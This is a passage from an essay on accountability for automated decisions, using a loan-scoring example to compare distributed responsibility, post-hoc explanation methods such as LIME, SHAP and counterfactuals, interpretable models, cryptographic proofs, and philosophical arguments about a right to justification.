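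The third step borrows from back-propagation, the method by which engineers train neural networks. The computer measures the error in the network's output and works backwards to adjust the strength of each connection, or weight. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

new weight = old weight − ∂E/∂w

where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error E changes as the weight w changes. A weight that made no difference to the error has a rate of zero and stays as it was. Floridi's default is much blunter, since it gives every agent in the network the same full responsibility. The comparison captures the direction of his method, from the bad result back to its causes, better than it captures the amounts.

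The amounts are closer to strict liability, a legal doctrine under which someone can be liable for damage they neither intended nor caused through carelessness. Courts commonly apply it to dangerous animals and defective products. Floridi uses it as inspiration for a moral rule and is not proposing a new law of damages. He also keeps responsibility with the individual agents rather than transferring it to the network as a whole.

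Floridi also borrows the idea of common knowledge from epistemic logic. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a public announcement makes the rule common knowledge among the three companies, each has a reason to check its own work and press the others to check theirs, perhaps before any applicant is harmed. Floridi cares more about preventing harm in this way than about punishing anyone.

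An agent can override the default by showing that it had no involvement. A second data supplier could do so easily if the lender didn't use its records for this application. Floridi uses two Dutch cases to illustrate another ground, the difficulty of correcting the situation. Dutch rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, and in 1948 the supreme court held all three cyclists in a row entirely responsible for breaking the rule, because each could easily have put it right. In 1931 the court had dealt with a row of four moored boats where the law allowed three. It held only the fourth responsible, since the other three, though also involved, could have done much less about it.

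A vendor that still updates the lender's software is like one of the cyclists, while a vendor that sold the software years ago and no longer has access to it is more like a boat that arrived early. Floridi would also allow intermediate cases, in which an agent is responsible in proportion to its ability to avoid the result.

Floridi accepts that holding people responsible without fault is sometimes unfair, and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks, telling people the rule in advance at least partly makes up for their lack of intention. He also points out that people already blame chief executives and ministers for mistakes they knew nothing about, so spreading responsibility across the network would refine an existing habit. But he concedes that resisting a bad decision is harder for some people than for others, since a successful executive can challenge a boss or resign more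 easily than a young employee can. Even the refused applicant might be held responsible under the rule, because without her application there would have been no refusal. She could presumably argue that she had no way to correct the supplier's records, but it seems harsh to make her defend herself at all.

Full responsibility may also make people too cautious. A careful supplier might stop selling debt records while a reckless one stays in business and relies on everyone else's checks. Floridi would still blame individuals for recklessness, and suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, much as firms insure themselves against liability. He does not test whether these would be enough.

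The most familiar complaint is that when everyone is responsible, no one takes responsibility. Floridi shares the worry, writing that too often "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He argues that this happens when people divide responsibility into shares small enough to ignore. Under his rule, the vendor's responsibility would not reduce the lender's. He also argues that the more people who stand to be blamed, the more likely one of them is to call for caution.

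That works for the cyclists because a court can sanction each of them. The three companies are harder to pursue because somebody has to identify the network before holding it responsible, and Floridi admits that this may sometimes be impossible in practice. Matthew Crain's research on data brokers, which Tsamados and colleagues cite, found that it is often impossible to trace data to its original source once it has entered the market. An ombudsman would therefore need records of where the debt information came from and the power to question a data supplier that the applicant has probably never dealt with.

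## The case for technical explanation

Suppose the ombudsman gets those records and a complete copy of the lender's model. If the model is the two-fact scoring rule, the ombudsman can read it in a minute. If it is a learned model with a thousand inputs, the ombudsman has a very long list of numbers and still cannot tell whether the debt record caused the refusal. The ombudsman could question and judge the lender but would have to take its word on the cause, because nobody outside the company could check.

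The main argument for technical measures is that a forum cannot judge a decision it cannot inspect, and inspecting a complex model takes technical work. People who hold this view can accept everything advocates of normative approaches say about duties and sanctions, except that they are enough.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, gave an early statement of the argument. They were a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists who studied when American law makes people explain their decisions. They found little consistency in when the law demands an explanation, but a good deal in what it wants to know. A useful explanation answers at least one of these questions:

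- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

An investigator can test what affected a decision by running the model again with altered inputs. She doesn't need to follow the calculation inside it, just as she doesn't need a map of a loan officer's neurons. To check whether race affected a loan refusal, she can submit the same application with only the race changed. A different result may be a legally sufficient explanation, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore recommended holding AI systems to roughly the standard of explanation that the law already sets for people, so that decision-makers cannot use software to avoid accountability.

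Someone has to prepare for technical explanation in advance. A doctor can usually say afterwards why she chose a treatment, but an investigator cannot rerun a program's decision if the program stored no record of its inputs. A lender may also have to collect facts that it must not use in decisions. For example, shopping habits can stand in for race, and nobody can check whether they do so in a particular model without knowing the race of some applicants. An ombudsman who asks for such data after a complaint may find that nobody collected it. Sanctions cannot recover records that were never kept, which is probably the best reason to treat technical work as part of accountability.

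A forum can sometimes judge a decision without inspecting how it was made. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that under strict liability for defective products, an injured person can win damages without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design. Statistics can reveal that a lender approves more men than women with similar finances, and some discrimination is visible only in statistics. But statistics cannot establish who was at fault in a particular refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanation works best when nobody can fully specify the aim of a decision and the inputs may be wrong, as with the applicant who had somebody else's debts on file.

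### Four ways to explain one decision

The best-known post-hoc methods all rely on running the model on altered inputs. They differ in how they summarise the results.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They assumed that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case.

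1. Describe the case by features that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some of these features at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum with only a few features in it, and report the numbers in that formula.

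In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g imitates f near the case, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is.

The lender's rule shows the effect of this weighting. The refused applicant has high income and high debt. If the weighting all but ignores the applicant who differs from her in both facts, the best simple formula is 30 + 20·I + 40·D. It gives the right score for her and for anyone who differs from her in one fact, but it gives 70 to an applicant with low income and low debt, whose actual score is 40. If all four kinds of applicant count equally, the best formula is 22.5 + 35·I + 25·D, which is off by 7.5 points for everybody and gives her 57.5 instead of 50. Low debt is worth 40 points in the first explanation and 25 in the second, so somebody has to decide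 how local a local explanation should be.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share a form. Each starts from a base value and adds a number for each input. To choose the numbers, they turned to Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, starts from the average score and follows how the average changes as the applicant's facts become known. When inputs interact, the change depends on the order in which the facts arrive, so SHAP takes the average over every possible order. The number for input j is

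φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The number of inputs is n, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

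Suppose all four kinds of applicant are equally common. The calculation for the refused applicant needs four averages.

1. With nothing known, the average score is (30 + 40 + 50 + 90) / 4 = 52.5.
2. With only her high income known, it is (50 + 90) / 2 = 70.
3. With only her high debt known, it is (30 + 50) / 2 = 40.
4. With both known, it is her own score of 50.

| Order | Change from high income | Change from high debt |
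|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 − 52.5 = +17.5 | 50 − 70 = −20 |
| Debt first | 50 − 40 = +10 | 40 − 52.5 = −12.5 |
| Average | +13.75 | −16.25 |

The two contributions sum to −2.5, the difference between her score of 50 and the average of 52.5. The lender could also have told her, just as accurately, that her income added 20 points and her debt added nothing. That explanation starts from the score of an applicant with low income and high debt, which is 30, while SHAP starts from the average score.

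The threshold is 80, so the average applicant would also be refused. SHAP has therefore explained why her score differs from the average by 2.5 points, but not why it is 30 points short of the threshold. The lender could instead apply SHAP to the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The base value is then 0.25, her income contributes +0.125 and her debt contributes −0.375, giving a total of 0.

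Lundberg and Lee prefer SHAP because of a theorem. Among methods that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers sum exactly to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. This could help an ombudsman who suspects the lender of choosing whichever method gives the most flattering explanation. The theorem does not specify how to average over unknown inputs, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so in practice programs estimate the values from samples.

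An anchor is a rule that fits the applicant and under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes anchors by two numbers, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision as the applicant, and coverage is the share of all cases that fit the rule. "Anyone with high debt is refused" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. "Anyone with high income is refused" also fits the applicant, but its precision is only 50%, so it would be a poor anchor.

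Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to leave the model's workings alone. In their example, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got the loan with £45,000. When engineers train a model, they hold the data fixed and adjust the model's numbers. The search for a counterfactual reverses this by holding the model fixed and adjusting the applicant, x, into an altered applicant, x′, who minimises

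λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered applicant's output is from the desired output y′, and the program raises λ until the two are close enough. The second part, d, is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one, and how it is defined determines what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between people, so that the units do not matter, then add the results. This tends to produce explanations that alter only a few facts.

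The search has only three alternatives to try for the refused applicant. A low income would have lowered her score to 30, and a low income with low debt would have given her 40. Changing only her debt to low would have raised her score to 90, and the lender would have approved her. She can understand this without seeing the formula, though it may not help her challenge the refusal.

It also applies only to her, since low debt would not have been enough for someone with a low income. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types of counterfactual, some of which describe how a model treats a whole class of cases. They find that nearly all existing methods produce the same type, which is specific to one case.

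### Faults that explanations have exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right about 94% of the messages it had not seen in training. LIME showed that the program depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

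On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, did worse on the original messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy on the original messages would have picked the wrong program, but people with no training in machine learning mostly picked the right one after looking at explanations of a few messages.

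In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad model for telling wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and the model classified animals by their background. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible reason rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the predictions twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

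Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and counterfactuals revealed a more serious fault in it. For the two black students in their sample, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction included changing their race to white. The researchers expected some bias because others had already used the dataset to study it. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the model ignores race. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change race, although the same network was using it.

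Medical models have had similar problems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites work by Zech and colleagues, whose neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine, not a medical finding. A model that uses such a shortcut can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin is a severe critic of post-hoc explanations, but she thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this problem.

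The best-known case, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. A less accurate system that produced readable rules had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger.

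The team assumed that the neural networks had found the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else might be wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have done well because of extra care. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact a single weight, so anyone could correct the asthma weight by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a newer type of readable model. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with suspiciously low risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. More testing on the same data would not have revealed these faults, because a model that treats asthma as protective makes better predictions about patients who received the usual care. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that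 the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under existing care, and that it becomes dangerous only when doctors use it to choose the care.

In all these cases, developers or researchers found the fault without a court, regulator or ombudsman. This may be typical. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues in which organisations often used explanations internally, for troubleshooting, and did not show them to users. Such checks can still serve accountability indirectly. If a routine explanation would have revealed the asthma problem, a forum can more easily judge a developer careless for not producing one.

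### Models that need no separate explanation

The pneumonia team found the asthma pattern by reading the model directly, without any post-hoc method. Rudin thinks all models for high-stakes decisions should be readable in this way. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets a false account, and people can't tell whether theirs is false.

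An explanation can misdescribe a model even if it matches every output. Rudin imagines a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in her data. A formula based on race could imitate the program fairly well, and someone using that formula could wrongly tell a defendant that the program marked him as a risk because he is black. She accuses ProPublica of a similar mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, the risk score from the Loomis case.

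Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
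- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ · number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a further rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Searching every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list in under a minute, and the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

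This result weakens the case for paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a large learned model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because the company keeps it secret. Rudin believes that people could read it if the company published it.

Lundberg and Lee assumed that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, and offered SHAP as a way to explain their predictions. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. Caruana and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for her view. Their readable models, GAM and GA2M, add up a contribution from each input, which can be shown on a chart. GA2M also includes contributions from some pairs of inputs. They compared these models with two kinds that are hard to read, random forests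 and LogitBoost. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned to hospital) than to one who did not.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
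| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

GA2M came first on one task and nearly tied the winner on the other. On a different pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, however, a neural network had scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The loss in performance from using a readable model seems to depend heavily on which one is chosen. It also depends on what counts as readable, since the GA2M pneumonia model has 56 charts, which a doctor can check one by one but can hardly keep in mind all at once.

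Rudin's case is therefore strong for a lender, whose data fits in a table. It is weaker for images, where she acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains, although she thinks engineers can make some of those models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. These comparisons are all from 2018 or earlier, so they do not cover the best current models. Even if readability does reduce accuracy, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that society might accept a slightly less accurate loan model if it could verify that the model does not discriminate.

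Rudin doubts that the market will produce interpretable models without outside pressure, since a company can charge for a secret model more easily than for three published rules. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* proposes a stricter rule, under which anyone using a black box must prove that no such interpretable model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely or never qualify. Rudin's milder option would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. The ban and the reporting requirement are both normative measures, but a regulator could enforce them only with people who know how to build good interpretable models. A theorem by Günther and colleagues lends Rudin some support, since it implies that SHAP and anchors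 are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth.

### Proof without disclosure

An interpretable model does not help an ombudsman if the lender shows her one rule and uses another. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose using cryptography to let decision-makers prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that they fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone, without having to publish the rule.

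They rely mainly on two tools. A cryptographic commitment is a short string of characters that the lender computes from a file and publishes. Nobody can work out the contents of the file from the string, and the lender cannot later produce a different file that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With such a proof, two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing how much either has.

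A lender could combine the tools as follows.

1. Before it takes any applications, it publishes a commitment to its scoring rule.
2. For each applicant, it publishes a commitment to the facts it used and another to its decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed decision.
4. Anyone can check the proofs, and can check that the commitment to the rule is the same for every applicant.
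5. If an applicant complains, the ombudsman orders the lender to open the commitments in her case and compares the contents with what the lender said.

A lender that cannot open its commitment has done something wrong, and the ombudsman may assume that the contents would count against it, much as courts do when a party destroys evidence. The lender can also prove facts about a secret rule, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if she were a man.

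Organisations could realistically use a different program from the one they showed the authorities. Kroll and colleagues report that many American jurisdictions require certified software in voting machines, but that officials have often used uncertified updates. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to secret court orders for surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done and prove that their actions are consistent, without alerting the people under investigation. The researchers found that the cryptography ran efficiently.

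The proofs cover the facts the lender entered, whether or not those facts are true. The applicant whose record lists somebody else's debts would still receive a valid proof that the lender had applied its usual rule to that record. Kroll and colleagues also state that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy. For example, a lender could prove that it had marked down every applicant who shopped at a cheap grocer.

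## The case that people are owed a justification

The lender that penalised customers of cheap grocers could also explain exactly why it refused each applicant without giving anyone a reason to accept the refusal. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that the lender owes a refused applicant a justification. An explanation may be part of that justification but cannot replace it.

Many researchers who develop explanation methods would accept this goal. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainability aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. The dispute is over how much a description of the model can help them do that.

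### The argument applied to a refused loan

The writers who hold this view differ on the details, but most of them rely on something like the following argument.

1. A causal account of a decision identifies what produced it.
2. A decision can have an accurate causal account and still be unacceptable.
3. A causal account therefore does not show that a decision is acceptable.
4. Anyone with power over things that seriously affect a person's life, and that she cannot easily do without, owes her reasons why the decisions are acceptable.
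5. A lender has this kind of power over a loan applicant.
6. The lender therefore owes her a justification, along with whatever causal account the justification needs.

The first step is close to a definition. The two-fact scoring rule can test the second. The lender tells the applicant that she scored 50 and that low debt would have raised her score to 90. Now suppose D stood for being born in the country instead of having low debt. A foreign-born applicant with a high income would also score 50, and the lender could tell him, just as accurately, that a local birthplace would have raised his score to 90. Most people would find only his refusal outrageous. Since the arithmetic is the same in both cases, they would be relying on their views about discrimination.

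A supporter of technical explanation can correctly reply that the explanation exposed the outrageous rule. So the third step is a modest claim. A causal account can be essential to judging a decision but not enough to settle the matter.

### How people get from an explanation to a verdict

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually rely on intuition to reach a verdict from an explanation, often without noticing. They call a learned model inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. Explanation methods address only inscrutability.

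Intuition worked well in the pneumonia study, because anyone who knew about asthma could see that it does not protect patients from dying. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Doctors could not have dismissed the pattern as an error, but they could not have explained it either. Intuition can also make a wrong explanation convincing. While writing about the wolves and huskies, the two disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they looked it up, and they suspect that the opposite explanation would have convinced them just as easily.

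They also discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computers stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company that found the pattern suggested that these people were informed consumers who made active choices. That may be right, but anyone could invent such a story after seeing the pattern. Some legal scholars would bar employers from using such a pattern if it disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could explain it. Computer scientists tend to leave a pattern in place unless it is obviously wrong. Both are default rules for strange cases, and neither helps anyone evaluate a particular case. If a lender's model deducted points for applying in the evening, an applicant who received a perfect explanation would still not know whether to object.

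Selbst and Barocas therefore want to know why the rules are what they are, which means looking at the choices people made in building and using the model. Credit scoring shows how much those choices matter. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 10% chance of defaulting on a loan of £1,000, and a default would cost the lender the whole sum. If p is the chance of default, then

expected profit = (1 − p) · interest − p · loan

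Three lenders could use this prediction in different ways.

| Lender's policy | Interest | Decision | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with a risk above 5% | £200 | Refused | None |
| Approve anyone likely to be profitable | £200 | Approved | £80 |
| Charge more where people have no other lender | £400 | Approved | £260 |

The model and its explanation are the same in every row. The £400 charge does not reflect a higher risk. Selbst and Barocas point out that people can condemn such predatory lending without knowing anything about the scoring model, and they conclude that debates about justifying a model are often about "policy in disguise". This supports the third step of the argument, but it also means an applicant could sometimes get a full justification, or show that there is none, without any explanation of the model.

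### Why the lender owes her reasons

The fourth step is a moral claim, and its supporters defend it in different ways. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases it on "informed self-advocacy". This is people's ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within an institution. It involves having a say in the rules, planning one's life under them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this because he never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court.

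Vredenburgh argues that an interest supports a right only if the interest is weighty, widespread and under threat, and the right is necessary to protect it and does not impose an intolerable burden. She applies this to institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot realistically avoid. She counts an institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods that matter to justice and that people would lose too much by forgoing. This seems to support the fifth step even though a refused applicant can try another lender. She also allows that the claim varies in strength. Explaining individual loan decisions matters more in a society where poorer people need credit to get an education, and less where the government makes banks use several different scoring models. By the same reasoning, the fifth step seems strongest when many lenders buy the same score.

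The right Vredenburgh defends is mainly a right to a justification. Decision-makers would have to state the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, which she calls a normative explanation. They would also have to give a causal explanation of what generally brings about an outcome, such as repaying a loan, but not of how the model arrived at an individual score.

Vredenburgh illustrates the need for reasons with Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. All the employers used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained of discrimination to the federal employment commission. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence would not have complained, because they would not have known why the employers thought the test was relevant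 or whether it was. This is plausible, but a single case cannot show how much more people achieve with reasons than with evidence alone.

The most serious objection Vredenburgh considers is that useful explanations may be impractical to provide. A simple account of a complex model may be too inaccurate to use, while an accurate one may be too complicated for most people to understand. Tailoring an account to each person would be expensive. She would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules and give people free experts and advocates, much as welfare claimants once had caseworkers. In Australia, a government program sent out mistaken debt notices because it assumed that welfare claimants earned their income evenly over the year, which seasonal workers did not. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

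If even a high-level description is impossible, Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. She would rule out opaque procedures that distribute serious harms or entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. She would allow more abstract explanations for benefits such as jobs, as long as all candidates were equally well placed to understand the criteria.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, start from the decision-maker's conduct instead. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both the handling of evidence and practical reasoning, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties about evidence cover accuracy, ignoring available evidence and relying on morally inadmissible evidence. For example, a lender might hold bank statements showing that a debt belongs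 to somebody else, but use a model that cannot take them into account. On this view, the lender would seem to wrong the applicant even if she never asked for an explanation and would have no use for one. Grant and colleagues treat such violations as a weighty but not always decisive consideration against opaque systems.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count Dishaw (2025) among those who think that informed self-advocacy is not enough and that the right needs a more basic foundation. They say they disagree with Dishaw about what a justification covers. For Huang and Grote, it concerns the use of a model on everybody. It has an epistemic part, which shows from the model's track record that it is reliable, and a moral part, which shows, for example, that it is fair. Dishaw holds that a justification must give the reasons for the particular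 decision. The case of the applicant with somebody else's debts on her record supports Dishaw's view, since a lender could have excellent grounds for using its model and still have no good reason to refuse her.

Seth Lazar makes an argument from political legitimacy in a paper summarised by his research group, MINT. He argues that governing power must meet a publicity requirement, so that people can widely know about it and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, adds that, for Lazar, those who authorise the power must be able to determine whether it is being used legitimately. On this view, both the applicant and the public are owed a justification. This argument fits a welfare office better than a small lender, although a company whose scores decide who can borrow across a country might well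 count as governing.

### Reasons written after the decision

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies the argument to credit scoring using a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification is how they defend it. A judgment sets out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, without describing which neurons fired in the judge's brain, and Górski thinks a bank should do the same for a customer. Telling a customer that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards a refusal belongs to the context of discovery, and he calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction" when customers get nothing else.

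His evidence includes his own research, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret text that explanation methods had marked as important. This suggests that the methods' raw output is unsuitable for sending to customers, but the research did not compare that output with a written justification.

The bigger difficulty is that a lender could write a persuasive justification that has nothing to do with why it refused the applicant. Its model might have refused them because of a pattern nobody has noticed, while the letter cites responsible lending. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a layer of expert rules because the models can generate false claims. But even if every sentence in the letter is true, the letter may not give the real grounds for the refusal. At the very least, someone should check that removing the stated reason would change the decision.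 The refusal with 50 points passes this test. The test requires a counterfactual explanation, so an honest justification often depends on a technical measure.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) find that giving reasons serves four purposes in law: improving the decision, supporting due process, respecting the people involved as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. A judge who has to write reasons may think more carefully, but an explanation computed for a customer does not improve the model's decision. They conclude that computed explanations serve only the last purpose well, which is risky because a convincing explanation can make people accept a bad decision. The argument is strongest for decisions made without human involvement. Even there, developers who expect to defend a model to an ombudsman might build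 a better one.

### The double-standard dispute

A human loan officer is also opaque. She may say that she refused someone because of his debts when his accent influenced her more, and she may not know it herself. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that people accept opaque decisions from one another and should not hold machines to a stricter standard. Peters (2022) summarises the argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*: people are usually satisfied when a human decision-maker gives simplified reasons instead of a full causal account, so simplified reasons should be enough for AI too.

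This is a good objection to demands for a complete account of a model's inner workings. It is weaker against a demand for justification, because a lender can be required to defend its refusals whether an officer or a model produced them. It does not apply to Vredenburgh, because the right she defends covers any institution of the relevant kind, including a bureaucracy that uses no computers.

Peters denies that people and machines are equally opaque. People who give reasons for their actions often adjust their later behaviour to fit those reasons. A loan officer who has told one applicant that debt was the problem will feel some pressure to treat the next indebted applicant the same way. A post-hoc explanation does not affect a model's later decisions in this way. How much pressure people feel is a question for psychologists, and agency laundering shows that organisations, at least, can offer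 reasons without being much constrained by them.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept and defend a double standard. As Taylor reports, they argue that automated systems should be more transparent than human beings. Some facts about lending support this view. A faulty scoring rule affects more people than a prejudiced loan officer does, because it applies to every applicant and not just those she sees. An investigator can also rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an officer, so a stricter standard is easier to meet for a model. Vredenburgh likewise thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because software can produce some explanations easily.

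A stricter standard may push lenders back to human officers, whose decisions are harder to test. Whether applicants would then be worse off depends on how biased and inaccurate the officers are compared with the model, which neither side can settle without evidence.

### Doubts about asking for explanations at all

Taylor thinks the moral case for explanations often requires reasons, which automated systems cannot provide. She compares asking a machine for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. In her example, a bank turns down a mortgage application, and the applicant learns that her lack of a long-term loan history made a difference. The applicant could still reasonably ask why loan history counts. It might show that a borrower is responsible, or it might only correlate with wealth, which would be a much less fair basis for the decision. She needs reasons to tell which is the case.

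Taylor also doubts that, for complex models, we can reliably find out even which facts made a difference. And a real right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

An advocate of justification can answer that the reasons should come from the lender, which decided to count loan history. Taylor replies that companies usually keep their reasons secret, but a duty to justify is meant to end that secrecy. Judging by outcomes also has limits in lending. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and figures on thousands of loans cannot show that one applicant's record contains somebody else's debts. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect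 individual autonomy.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject both a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and a right based on public reason. They accept that explanations are sometimes important but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their argument leaves room for narrower duties, such as one that applies only to lenders.

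Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that laypeople could use the explanations they would get. According to Huang and Grote's summary of the argument, interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. The alternative is a division of labour like the one behind public trust in science, in which experts test the model and assure the public that it meets the right standards. Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts partly addresses this doubt. The two proposals still differ in whether the experts work for the applicant or vouch for the system to the public, and an applicant with a mistaken debt record would presumably prefer an expert of her own.

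In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to requiring explanations from AI as such, arguing that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, not from what made it. Most accounts of justification can accept this. The catch in his title is harder to answer. He argues that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that those people could write an ordinary program using those considerations instead of using machine learning.

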